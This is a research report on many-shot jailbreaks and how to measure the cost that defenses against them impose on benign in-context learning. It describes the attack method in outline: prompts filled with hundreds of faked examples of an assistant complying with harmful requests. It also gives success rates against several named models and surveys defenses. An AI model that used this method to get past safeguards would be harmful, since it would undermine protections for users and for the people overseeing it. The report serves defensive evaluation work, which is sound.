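# Measured costs to benign in-context learning from many-shot jailbreak defenses

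## Many-shot jailbreaks, the defenses, and what they might damage

In-context learning is a large language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) illustrates this with a prompt that lists "banana yellow, grass green, blood red" and ends with "sky". A capable model continues with "blue", inferring the task from the three complete pairs without being told to name colors. Each pair is a shot, an example in the prompt made up of a question and its answer.

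People rely heavily on in-context learning. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that lists English words with their French translations, after which the model translates the next English word without being told to. The same technique improves results in summarization and arithmetic, and it works for tasks a user has just made up, where it is hardest to replace.

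A many-shot jailbreak uses this ability against the model's safety training. The attacker fills the prompt with tens to hundreds of examples of an assistant misbehaving, then adds the real request. To build such prompts, Anil and colleagues had a model without harmlessness training write hundreds of compliant answers to harmful questions. They shuffled the question-answer pairs, formatted them as a conversation between a user and an assistant, added the target question at the end and sent it all as a single message. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language summary of the work, notes that the model will probably still refuse if the prompt contains only a handful of fake exchanges.

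A model that would refuse a harmful request often answers it when the prompt includes many examples, or shots, of an assistant complying with such requests. On requests for deceptive content, Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer 0.4% of the time after one shot, 18% after 32 and 73% after 205. For violent or hateful requests, the figures were 0%, 4% and 39%. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. On a set of yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits, around 128 shots were enough to make every model tested answer as a psychopath would.

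### The power law and what a defender can read from it

The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack, is a crude measure when it sits near zero. A model can drift a long way toward a harmful answer before it first gives one. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured negative log-likelihood, or NLL: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a given answer. Lower means more probable. For a one-word answer, an NLL of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 14%, and an NLL of 0.25 to about 78%. (For longer answers, Anil and colleagues add up the NLL over all the answer's tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, while Ackerman and Panickssery average it per token, so nobody should compare the raw numbers across the two papers.)

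Averaged over many harmful questions, the NLL of the harmful answer fell with the number of shots n according to a power law:

expected NLL = C n^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls, and K is a floor that the curve approaches but never crosses. If K is zero, then log NLL = log C − α log n, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The slope shows how fast examples change the model's behavior. The intercept, log C, is the value at one shot, since zero has no logarithm, but Anil and colleagues treat it as a guide to how likely the harmful answer is with no examples.

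A defender wants the line to be high and flat, but flatness matters more. In a made-up example with C = 2, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the NLL starts at 2 and falls to 0.25 after 64 shots. If a defense doubles C, the attacker needs 256 shots to reach 0.25, which stops the attack only if 256 shots don't fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can take in. If a defense instead leaves C at 2 and cuts α to 0.1, the attacker needs about a billion shots.

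Anil and colleagues acknowledge that a higher intercept might be enough for a deployed model with a limited context window. But they worry that an attacker can lower the intercept again by combining the attack with other jailbreaks. They conclude that a lasting fix has to reduce the slope on harmful tasks or raise the floor K.

The problem for ordinary users comes from the slope. A flat line means examples no longer change what the model does. Defenses aim for this on harmful examples, but on a user's list of French translations it would mean the model had stopped learning from the prompt.

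### Do the attack and ordinary learning share a mechanism?

Anil and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to six question-answering datasets on logic, trivia, common sense and other topics unrelated to safety: LogiQA, TruthfulQA, Winogrande, TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and CREAK. In each, the NLL of the target answer fell as a power law in the number of shots. They ran these tests on the base model from which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 2.0, so the harmless curves and most of the harmful ones come from different stages of the same model's training.

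From this they inferred that if the circuits behind the jailbreak (the parts of the network that carry it out) also produce in-context learning in general, it may be hard to protect against the jailbreak without damaging in-context learning. This inference motivates much of the concern about defenses, but the shared circuits are a hypothesis, and they did not trace the circuits in the paper.

The matching curves are some evidence for a shared mechanism, but weaker evidence than they may seem, because quite different processes can produce a power law. In the paper's own toy model, early layers gather the information in each shot onto that shot's last token, one attention head averages over those tokens, and later layers use the average to answer the final question. An average over n randomly drawn shots varies around its long-run value, and it varies less as n grows. The first-order effect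 of this variation cancels out in expectation, which leaves an effect proportional to 1/n, so the expected success rate approaches its limit as a power law. The derivation doesn't depend on whether the shots are harmful. That is consistent with a shared mechanism, but it would be equally consistent with two separate heads each doing their own averaging. Anil and colleagues left testing the toy mechanism to future work.

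A second piece of evidence is that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from examples and also took fewer shots to jailbreak.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tracked the internal activations (the intermediate values a network computes) for a fixed harmful question in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As the number of harmful shots rose from 1 to 16, the activations moved steadily from the region typical of harmful prompts to the region typical of harmless ones. They suggest that examples in a prompt act approximately like small steps of fine-tuning on those examples. The algebra is a first-order approximation, and it applies equally to benign examples such as French vocabulary. If the account is right, it favors the view that many-shot jailbreaks and benign in-context learning share a mechanism.

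The best evidence on the other side comes from *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They tested Llama and Qwen models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that the prompt's length mattered more than its content. On the Llama models, attacks using harmless question-and-answer pairs or meaningless "Lorem ipsum"-style filler succeeded at least as often as attacks using harmful pairs. In some ranges, adding examples made the attack less successful, whereas more examples normally improve in-context learning. Kim and colleagues suggest that the attack exploits mechanisms beyond in-context learning.

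This is a serious challenge, with two qualifications. Their main experiments began each prompt with an instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave, so they were not testing quite the same attack. And a long run of harmless pairs still shows an assistant answering every question, which is a pattern a model could copy, although this doesn't explain the filler text. If part of the weakness is that safety training fades in long prompts, a defense could repair that part without affecting in-context learning. The hypothesis could therefore be true of one model or one defense and false of another, which can be tested by measuring in-context learning before and after the defense is added.

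### The defenses

Targeted fine-tuning continues a model's training on many-shot attack prompts paired with safe answers. In Anthropic's experiments, this mostly moved the intercept, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery report a much flatter slope for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Broader safety training uses supervised or reinforcement learning on a wider range of conversations, in the hope that the model's caution carries over to many-shot prompts. Two recent methods, MTSA and MUSE, train models on conversations in which an attacker works toward a harmful request over several turns.

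In input sanitization, the company running a chat model strips role tags from user-supplied text so that a fake dialogue looks less like a real one. These tags mark which text comes from the system, the user or the assistant. Filtering goes further and blocks the prompt, or removes parts of it, when a detector flags it as suspicious.

Another approach adds text to the prompt, usually a warning or a sample refusal. In one of Anthropic's tests, a warning placed before and after the user's text cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

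Activation steering changes the model's internal activations while it is producing an answer, by adding a vector that researchers have chosen to represent the desired behavior. It requires access to those activations, so a customer who can only send prompts to a commercial service cannot use it.

### Whether current models are still open to the attack

Chen and colleagues report the most direct recent measurements. With 32 shots and no added defense, the attack succeeded on 10.2% of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark against GPT-4o and 10.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 shots, it succeeded on 10.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3. Small open models were far more vulnerable, with a success rate of 63.5% against Llama-3.1-8B. The exact figures for small models call for some caution because the paper gives two different 32-shot rates for Qwen2.5-7B. The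 rate is 39.5% in the main results but 22.0% in a test of longer prompts, where it reaches 39.5% at 256 shots. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

The evidence for newer models is indirect, since much of their protection sits outside the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bug bounty in which an estimated 183 active participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet while separate classifiers screened its inputs and outputs. None of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking, which the paper reports does work on models without such classifiers. The result shows that classifiers can stop the attack, but the ones tested refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which is too much for a product. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with new classifiers that detect jailbreak attempts and prevent the main model from responding.

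Jailbreaks still succeed against frontier models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the strongest family of attacks, tree-of-attacks, succeeded on 5.0% of harmful goals against Fable 5, 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. Tree-of-attacks is an automated search that keeps rewriting a prompt until something works, whereas many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that every weakness it found in frontier models belonged to a known class of attack. In a test closer to many-shot jailbreaking, the security vendor Adversa AI hid harmful requests inside short pattern-completion tasks and succeeded 60% of the time against GPT-5.4, compared with 0% against GPT-5.

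So learning from examples can still be used to jailbreak at least one 2026 model. However, none of these figures is a many-shot success rate for a current flagship model, and a product with added safeguards may resist an attack that would still work on the underlying model alone.

### Four things a defense could cost

A defense can fail its users in several ways, and published evaluations tend to check some of them and not others.

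- Over-refusal: the model refuses harmless requests, typically ones that look dangerous on the surface.
- Lower general ability: it does worse at mathematics, factual questions or conversation.
- Worse reading of long documents: it misses or muddles information in a long text.
- Weaker learning from examples: harmless shots improve its answers less than they did before.

From here on, this report covers weaker learning from examples, which a defense can cause without changing the other three measures. Suppose a company sorts customer complaints into forty categories it invented and puts two hundred labeled complaints into the prompt, but a defense has made the model discount long runs of question-and-answer pairs. The model then assigns complaints to categories more or less as it would with no examples, and the company gets worse labels with no error message. The model still accepts the task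 and still solves school mathematics problems, because it learned how in training. It can also still find a clause in a long contract, because the contract isn't a run of examples.

Standard benchmarks miss this because most of them test what a model already knows, so a strong model loses little by ignoring the few worked examples a prompt may include. Chen and colleagues tested their defense more broadly than most papers do, using two sets of harmless prompts to check for over-refusal, five benchmarks of general ability and two of long-document reading. None of the nine measures whether performance improves as more harmless shots are added. Ackerman and Panickssery did include a separate check on in-context learning, a small task on sequences of ones and zeros.

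Some designers of defenses take the risk to benign in-context learning seriously. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), which covers models that read images as well as text, rejects the option of using its detector to delete harmful examples from the prompt, because editing the user's examples could damage the model's ability to generalize from them. Its defense keeps the user's examples and adds harmless ones when the detector indicates they are needed. This is a sensible precaution, but adding examples also changes what the model has to learn from, so the effect on harmless tasks still needs measuring.

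## Choosing benign tasks that would reveal a loss

A test can show that a defense has weakened in-context learning only if the undefended model learned from the examples. Most harmless tasks that researchers run after adding a defense fail this condition, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the defense preserved in-context learning.

### What the task needs

Choosing a task starts with the undefended model's learning curve, which plots its accuracy against the number of shots. The curve has to keep rising over the range of shots an attacker would use. If accuracy is the same at 4 shots as at 200, a defense could make the model ignore the other 196 examples without changing the score.

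Performance on many ordinary tasks stays flat as examples are added. In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) tested 12 models on prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Classification improved steadily with more examples and summarization improved more slowly, but translation and most reasoning tasks showed no clear trend. Mathematics improved only when strong models were given examples with worked solutions.

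The curve must also be high enough for a drop to show. *LongICLBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a dataset called Discovery, in which the model has to choose among 174 words and phrases that can link two sentences. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 14% and every other model scored about zero, which left almost nothing for a defense to lower. Those models are more than two years old and current ones may do much better, so an evaluator should draw the curve for the model under test.

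A rising curve doesn't show that a model is learning from the examples if it can guess the rule without them. Suppose a prompt labels film reviews "positive" and "negative". The model could infer the task from those two words and do well without learning which review goes with which label. *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (2023) cites a 2022 experiment by Min and colleagues in which models still performed reasonably well on some tasks with the pairing of inputs and labels scrambled. An evaluator can run the same check on the undefended model. If accuracy stays high with scrambled labels, the task doesn't measure learning from the examples. The scrambling has to be thorough, because *MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) found that models kept decent accuracy when three-quarters of the examples were wrong. Presumably they could still learn the rule from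 the remaining quarter.

The same worry applies to some of the benign curves that Anil and colleagues fitted. One of their datasets was TriviaQA, where earlier questions and answers seldom contain the answer to the next question. When the NLL of the right answer falls anyway, the model is probably learning the expected form of an answer, such as a short name with no explanation. That is real in-context learning, but a defense could leave it intact and still stop the model from learning an unfamiliar rule.

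The benign prompt should also look like an attack to whatever part of the system the defense changes. The clearest case is input sanitization, which can't affect a benign prompt that has no role tags, so the score must match the score without the defense. A fair test puts the harmless examples into the same fake dialogue that an attacker would write, with the same tags and a similar number of shots and total length.

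Finally, if the defense involves training, the benign task should not closely resemble any task in the training data. Otherwise the test may show only that training preserved performance on the kind of task being tested.

### The parity task

Ackerman and Panickssery check in-context learning with a parity task based on *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) by Agarwal, Singh and colleagues. Each example is a string of 16 ones and zeros followed by 16 words, each "even" or "odd". The prompt contains between 1 and 64 examples and no instructions.

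The usual rule for a parity task of this shape is a running count: each word tells whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. With four digits in place of 16, a prompt with two examples and a new string would look like this:

    1 0 1 1   odd odd even odd
    0 0 1 0   even even odd odd
    0 1 1 0

In the top line, the running count of ones is 1, 1, 2, 3. For the new string it is 0, 1, 2, 2, so the correct continuation is "even odd even even".

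This is a clever choice in some ways because, without examples, the model has no indication that it should answer a string of digits with evens and odds, so any correct answers are due to the prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery also found in preliminary tests that performance rose with the number of examples, up to a point.

But the examples carry less information than you might expect from their number. The most tempting wrong rule names each digit separately, "odd" for 1 and "even" for 0. For the top line, that gives "odd even odd odd", which is wrong at the second word. A single 16-digit example will almost always rule it out. So the later examples probably help the model apply the rule reliably more than they help reveal it. That still produces a rising curve in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A 2026 flagship model might recognize running parity after one or two shots and get everything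 right from there, which would make its curve flat and useless for revealing a loss.

The parity task also looks little like the attack. Ackerman and Panickssery fitted 48 attack examples into a window of 8,192 tokens, up to about 170 tokens each. A parity example has 32 symbols and doesn't resemble a person asking a question and an assistant answering it. If a defense trained the model to be less influenced by long runs of dialogue, the parity task might not reveal that effect.

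The parity task also resembles some of the training data. To help the model keep its in-context learning, Ackerman and Panickssery mixed a small number of number-sequence prediction tasks into the fine-tuning set of roughly 4,000 examples. They put all the examples for these tasks inside the user's message and trained the model on the final answer. Parity is a different task, but it also involves a computer-generated rule about strings of digits. The fine-tuned model matched the original on parity, which is good evidence that in-context learning survives on tasks of this kind, but much weaker evidence that it survives on tasks like sorting customer complaints.

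### Classification with many labels

Classification is the task known to improve fastest as examples are added to the prompt, and it resembles what many users do with long lists of examples. Standard datasets include BANKING77, in which the model assigns a bank customer's message to one of 77 intents, and CLINC150, which covers requests to a general assistant.

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) contains the version best suited to testing a defense. It uses five datasets with 6 to 151 labels, balances the number of examples per label, and varies the number of shots to produce prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. It also replaces every label with a number, so a model has to learn the labels from the examples. With the original labels, a model could guess that a question about a city calls for "location".

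Numbered labels limit accuracy at low shot counts. If the prompt holds 64 examples and there are 151 labels, at least 87 labels never appear, and the model can't infer their numbers. Its accuracy on a balanced test set therefore can't exceed about 42%, however well it learns. A dataset with fewer labels would be better for testing a defense at 48 or 64 shots. One option is TREC Fine, another HELMET dataset, which has 50 question types.

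Li and colleagues measured prompt length in rounds, each showing every label once. On BANKING77, increasing the length from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens either nearly doubled an open model's accuracy or made the model fail completely, and going beyond three rounds helped little. They also found that the position of a label's examples in the prompt could dramatically change the results for some models, which were biased toward labels that came late. A comparison should therefore give the defended and undefended models the examples in the same order.

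One of their datasets, DialogRE, is unusually close to the attack's format because its examples are dialogues, taken from the television series *Friends*. The model has to name the relation between two people or things mentioned, choosing from 36 options. Examples average 226 tokens, which is longer than the attack examples above. The drawback is that the task is hard. Only GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o kept improving as Li and colleagues added examples, while the other models peaked between 13,000 and 25,000 tokens.

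There is a deeper problem with classification, which is that a model can do it by lookup. If the customer's message is "my card hasn't arrived", the model may only need to find the one earlier example about a missing card and copy its label. Zou and colleagues tested for this with a ratio. They removed the 10% of examples most similar to the test question and measured the score, then put those back, removed the 10% least similar and measured again:

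sample learning ratio = score without the least similar ÷ score without the most similar

If a model scores 80 without the dissimilar examples and 60 without the similar ones, the ratio is 1.33, which means the model is relying on the similar ones. The ratio was averaged over seven prompt lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. It was high for classification and close to 1 for mathematics, summarization and most of the symbolic puzzles. On BANKING77 and CLINC150, two large models scored nearly as well with only the most similar tenth of the examples as with all of them, especially in long prompts.

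This matters because the examples in a many-shot jailbreak are a random assortment of harmful questions, and the model seems to copy the general habit of answering them rather than rely on lookup. A defense could weaken the model's ability to learn a general pattern from many examples without affecting lookup, and BANKING77 would not reveal the loss.

Tasks with ratios near 1, which Zou and colleagues call all-sample learning, may not reveal a loss, because the model may be ignoring the examples rather than drawing on all of them. When Zou and colleagues compared new examples with repeated copies of old ones, some of these tasks gained little from the new ones. Llama-3.1-8B's average on the lookup-heavy tasks rose from 32 at 1,000 tokens to 71 at 64,000, while its average on the all-sample tasks rose only from 37 to a peak of 41. If a defense removed half of what the model learns from the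 added examples, the loss would be about 19 points on the lookup-heavy tasks and 2 on the all-sample tasks.

### Translation and rule-finding

French translation is a poor test for a loss of in-context learning, because the model can already translate French. The examples only have to identify the task, and one or two are enough for that.

Translation seems to be a better test when the model has barely seen the language, because it then has to learn the words from the examples. Some long-context tests use Kalamang and Zhuang, two rare languages, for this reason, and give the model a vocabulary book to translate with. The model can't guess the answers, but a defense aimed at fake dialogues may never react to a vocabulary book, because it isn't a series of questions and answers. When researchers did use translated sentence pairs as shots, as Zou and colleagues did with the FLORES-200 dataset,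 adding more pairs improved performance only slightly. An evaluator who wants to use translation should first confirm that performance in the chosen language improves with more shots.

Rule-finding tasks come closest to testing whether a model can combine many examples. Yan and colleagues took short functions from collections of programming exercises, had GPT-4o write code to generate inputs for each, and ran the functions to get the outputs. The model sees input-output pairs, but not the function, and has to give the output for a new input. They kept 693 functions and tested 15 models with 4 to 2,048 examples.

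A lot of functions are too easy to be useful here. Nobody needs 100 examples to work out that a function adds two numbers. To find those that reward a long prompt, Yan and colleagues defined a score D from the average accuracy of five models:

D₁ = (mean accuracy at 64 and 128 shots) − (mean accuracy at 16 and 32 shots)

D₂ = (mean accuracy at 32, 64 and 128 shots) − (mean accuracy at 4, 8 and 16 shots)

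D = (D₁ + D₂) / 2

They then predicted D from features of each function, mainly a language model's rating of its difficulty, and selected the 300 functions with the highest predictions as MIR-Core. They used predictions to avoid tailoring the test to the five models the scores came from.

If an evaluator picks the tasks on which the undefended model's curve rose most, some of that rise will be due to chance and won't recur when the defended model is tested. The defense will then appear to have caused a loss even if it did nothing. The evaluator can avoid this by selecting tasks on one set of questions and then running both versions of the model on another.

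Yan and colleagues also ran a control that defense evaluations could use. They lengthened a 16-example prompt by repeating either one example many times or all 16 equally. Prompts with new examples did better than repeated-example prompts of the same length, so the models were using the added information, although the benefit was close to zero for Mistral Large 2. The advantage shrank beyond 512 shots. If the gap between new and repeated examples narrows after the defense, the model is learning less from the new examples.

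MIR-Core's weakness is that its curves are shallow even after all this selection. GPT-4o got about 52% right with 16 examples and 57% with both 64 and 256. Most models stopped improving by 256 shots. Claude 3.5 Haiku often mistook the final input for part of an unfinished dataset and refused to answer. Refusals like that would look like a failure to learn, so they need a separate count.

No single dataset is enough. A reasonable set would include a classification task with numbered labels, because its curve is steep, and MIR-Core, because it tests learning that lookup can't replace, both written as dialogues. DialogRE is worth adding if the model is strong enough to improve on it. Parity is easy to add and allows a comparison with Ackerman and Panickssery.

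### What the usual substitutes measure

Most studies of defenses use none of these and rely on well-known benchmarks of other abilities.

MT-Bench measures whether a model can hold a conversation and follow instructions. It consists of open-ended questions, each with a follow-up turn, and GPT-4 grades the replies. GSM8K is a set of school-level math word problems. Neither benchmark depends on a long list of examples.

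Loong uses long prompts, but its questions require the model to gather information from several documents at once, so it tests reading. Yen and colleagues tested 59 models on seven kinds of long-prompt task and found that scores on the different kinds correlated only weakly, so a model that reads well may not learn well from examples.

OR-Bench and XSTest measure over-refusal. OR-Bench has toxic requests that the model should refuse and harmless ones that look toxic, and Ackerman and Panickssery used 200 of each. XSTest includes questions like how to kill a process on a computer.

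The table compares the benign tests used by Ackerman and Panickssery with those used by Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues cover six defenses: the safety-training methods MTSA and MUSE, a filter for improbable text, an instruction to put safety first, a set of sample refusals, and their own method, SafeEnd, which adds one sample refusal after the user's request.

| Benign test | Ackerman and Panickssery | Chen and colleagues | Requires learning from examples? |
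|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 1 to 64 shots | Yes | No | Yes |
| MT-Bench | Yes | Yes | No |
| Held-out harmless conversations | Yes | No | No |
| OR-Bench | Yes | No | No |
| XSTest and OKTest (over-refusal) | No | SafeEnd and MUSE only | No |
| GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and GPQA (mathematics, knowledge, science) | No | Yes | No |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | No | Yes | No |
| Loong | No | Yes | No |
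| LongBench v2 | No | Yes, total score only | A small part |

### The small part of LongBench v2 that qualifies

*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) is the only substitute with some claim to test in-context learning. It has 503 multiple-choice questions about long texts, and 81 of them (16%) are categorized as long in-context learning. Most of the 81 don't fit that name well. Forty are questions about user manuals, and 20 are translations from Kalamang or Zhuang with the help of a vocabulary book. Only 21 require the model to label something new from labeled examples. These 21 are well designed, because Bai and colleagues anonymized the labels so that the model could learn them only from the prompt, but they make up just 4% of the benchmark.

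A total score can't reveal much about 4% of the questions. Suppose a model answers 58% of the 21 correctly, and a defense destroys its ability to learn from examples, so it falls to the 25% expected from guessing. It loses about seven questions, and its total drops by 1.4 percentage points. A reader would mistake that for noise or a small general decline. Each question also comes with a fixed prompt, so even a separate score for the 21 would give only one point on a learning curve.

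The problem is worse for small models. Bai and colleagues ran several models with and without the long text. On the 81 questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 19 correctly with the text (23.5%) and 20 without it (24.7%). The text did not improve its score, so a defense had no benefit to remove. GPT-4o did benefit, scoring 58.0% with the text and 32.1% without it. Llama-3.1-8B is the model that Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned and one of the two on which Chen and colleagues tested all six defenses. For that model, an unchanged LongBench v2 score is no evidence that in-context learning survived.

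## Measuring the loss

To measure what a defense costs, an evaluator compares the learning curve of the defended model with the curve of the same model without the defense. The steps are:

1. Choose several shot counts, such as 1, 4, 16 and 64, with the longest prompt about as long as a real attack.
2. For each test question, draw 64 examples. Use one of them for the one-shot prompt, that one and three more for the four-shot prompt, and so on.
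3. Give exactly the same questions and examples, in the same order, to both versions of the model.
4. Plot both curves.
5. Compare the scores at each shot count, and then compare how much each version gained between the fewest shots and the most.

The last step matters because a defense can leave the starting score alone and still flatten the curve. Here is an invented example:

| Shots | Without the defense | With the defense | Loss |
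|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 0 points |
| 4 | 61% | 58% | 3 points |
| 16 | 74% | 64% | 10 points |
| 64 | 83% | 68% | 15 points |

A one-shot test shows no loss from the defense, but the gain from extra examples falls by about half, from 31 points to 16. The defended model reaches 68% with 64 examples, while the undefended model would reach it with about 8.

With a second invented defense, the model scores 47%, 56%, 69% and 78%. Each score is 5 points lower than without the defense, but the gain from the first score to the last is still 31 points. The model has become worse at the task in general, or refuses some of the questions, but it learns from examples as well as it did before.

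The order of the examples adds noise to the results. Kim and colleagues ran each attack experiment five times, shuffling the examples differently each time. Benign tests can do the same, provided they use the same five orders with and without the defense.

Kim and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behavior and can bias the score. It's better to keep the temperature users will get and sample several answers per question. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the score.

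### Accuracy or NLL?

Accuracy is easy to understand but misses small changes. Suppose the undefended model gives the right label a probability of 90% and the defended model gives it 60%. The right label is still each model's top choice, so accuracy at temperature zero stays the same, but the NLL rises from 0.11 to 0.51. Using probabilities also removes the randomness of sampling an answer. In the same worked example, Miller finds that scoring the probability of the right answer, instead of one sampled answer, cuts the variance by two-thirds.

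However, NLL also changes when only the model's style changes. Suppose a defense makes the model open 39% of its answers with a polite phrase, whatever the number of shots. The bare label now gets 61% of its former probability, which adds 0.5 to its NLL at every shot count. In the earlier made-up curve with C = 2 and α = 0.5, the NLL falls from 2 at one shot to 0.25 at 64. With the polite phrase, it falls from 2.5 to 0.75. The drop is 1.75 in both cases, so the model has learned just as much. But adding a constant (raising K in the power law) flattens the line on a log-log plot, and the slope between those two points falls from 0.5 to 0.29. Someone who looked only at the slope would wrongly conclude that the defense had reduced in-context learning.

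One remedy is to compare the drops in NLL directly as well as the slopes. On a classification task, the evaluator can also rescale the probabilities of the allowed labels to add up to one, which removes the effect of the polite phrase. This rescaling doesn't work for open-ended answers.

A falling NLL can also make a model look as if it has learned more than it has. Kim and colleagues found that the NLL of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B fell steadily as they added shots, while the attack success rate stayed near zero over most of the range. On a harmless task, the model may be picking up the form of an answer, as it probably does on TriviaQA. Classification experiments can check for this by also tracking the NLL of some wrong labels. If it falls as fast as the NLL of the correct labels, the model has learned only the format.

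Accuracy also depends on style, because software has to pick the answer out of the model's text. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only that software, and one model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, moved from 23.2% to 56.6%. A defense that changes how the model lays out its answers could lower measured accuracy in the same way, even if the model solves just as many problems. So it's worth reporting both measures and, where they disagree, reading some of the raw answers.

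### Scores close to guessing

No measure of loss is informative if the undefended model can barely do the task. On LongBench v2, Chen and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.0% without a defense and 26.8% with SafeEnd, their method of adding a sample refusal after the user's request. They count this difference of one question out of 503 as part of the evidence that SafeEnd preserves performance.

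Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error from testing on a limited set of questions, is

√(0.27 × 0.73 / 503) ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 points.

The undefended model scores only one standard error above guessing. If SafeEnd had reduced it to guessing, the expected drop would have been only 2.0 points, or about ten questions. Always choosing option C would have beaten both the defended and undefended models, since C is correct about 30% of the time, according to Bai and colleagues.

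Bai and colleagues also tested the same model themselves and got 30.0%, 3 points higher than Chen and colleagues did. That gap is bigger than any loss Chen and colleagues report for this model on this benchmark. The biggest loss is 2.5 points, after safety training with MTSA, when the model scored 24.5%, slightly below guessing. So these results can't establish that MTSA did damage or that SafeEnd did none.

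The benchmark can reveal a larger loss in stronger models because they start from higher scores. GPT-4o scored 54.2% without a defense and 53.9% with SafeEnd, and *RBS-Attention* (Song, Wei and Peng, 2026) reports 39.4% for the open model Qwen3-32B. Before testing any defense, an evaluator should check that the undefended model scores many standard errors above guessing at the highest shot count, and that its gain from the extra shots is also many standard errors above zero.

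### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

McNemar's test is a common way to compare two versions of a model. It uses only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) adapts it to detect losses in accuracy. If the change did no harm overall, the new version should have got about half of those questions wrong. Suppose a defense changed the result on 100 questions, 60 for the worse and 40 for the better. With no real loss, the chance of a split at least that bad is about 3%, so most researchers would call the loss significant. If they had run a tenth as many questions and found 6 for the worse and 4 for the better, the chance would be 38%, and they would not call the same rate of loss significant.

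Any defense will appear harmless if the test is small enough. Singh makes this point about compressed models, which store their weights at lower precision to save memory. None of 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original included a limit, stated in advance, on how large a difference would count as negligible.

A non-inferiority test fixes this by reversing the burden of proof. The evaluator chooses a margin m before running anything and assumes that the defense costs at least that much. The defense passes only if the data rule that out. With a 5% chance of wrongly passing a defense whose true loss equals the margin, the rule is

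observed loss + 1.645 × standard error < m

The number of questions follows from how often a harmless defense should pass. If the true loss is zero, there is an 80% chance that the observed loss will be below 0.842 standard errors. To pass 80% of the time, then, the margin has to equal 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors. When each version answers its own separate set of n questions and both have accuracy p, the standard error of the difference is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n gives

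n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

At 80% accuracy and a 2-point margin, that is 6.18 × 0.32 / 0.0004, or about 4,950 questions for each version.

Pairing, which means testing both versions on the same questions, greatly reduces the number of questions needed. The evaluator can then replace 2p(1 − p) with d, the share of questions that exactly one version gets right. Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, Singh found a median d of 12%, which would require 1,855 questions. Pairing cut the number needed by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7, depending on the benchmark. A defense might change more answers than compression does, so it makes sense to estimate d from a few hundred questions first.

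Singh uses this formula for equivalence tests, which have to rule out a gain as well as a loss. The sample sizes it gives are too low for that purpose, because a model with no true difference would pass both halves of the test only about 60% of the time. The formula is right for a non-inferiority test, which only has to rule out a loss, but it assumes that the true loss is zero. If the true loss is 1 point, the distance to a 2-point margin halves and the paired test needs about 7,400 questions.

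It's also worth reporting d, because two models can have equal scores but differ on many questions. In 145 of Singh's comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, and in 128 of those they got different questions right. Similarly, a defense could help with common labels and hurt with rare ones without changing the overall score.

### Choosing the margin

A two-point loss is small if the examples added 31 points, as in the invented example, but large on MIR-Core, the set of rule-finding tasks, where GPT-4o gained only about 5 points between 16 and 64 shots. A defense could erase 40% of that gain and stay within a two-point margin. It is better to set the margin as a share of the undefended model's gain, such as 10%.

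This makes steep learning curves very useful. Testing the gain takes about twice as many questions as testing a single score, because the gain combines the noise from two shot counts (assuming the two are independent). With d at 12% for both, a margin of 3.1 points on the invented task requires about 1,500 questions. A margin of 0.5 points on MIR-Core requires about 59,000, which is more than most people would run.

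Readers may want a different margin from the one the evaluator chose, so *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a paper on what models can report about their own computation, gives the smallest margin its data would support. For a non-inferiority test, that is the observed loss plus 1.645 standard errors. For SafeEnd on LongBench v2, it is 4.8 points if the two runs are treated as separate samples. Chen and colleagues don't report how many answers changed, but if 12% did, a paired analysis would reduce the margin to 2.7 points. Both margins are larger than the 2.0 points the model could have lost.

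The opposite mistake is to treat every statistically significant loss as important, when even a trivial loss becomes significant with enough questions. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four models, but all were 4.8 points or less, well inside its 10-point margin. That margin would be far too generous for most defenses, but judging differences against a margin is sound.

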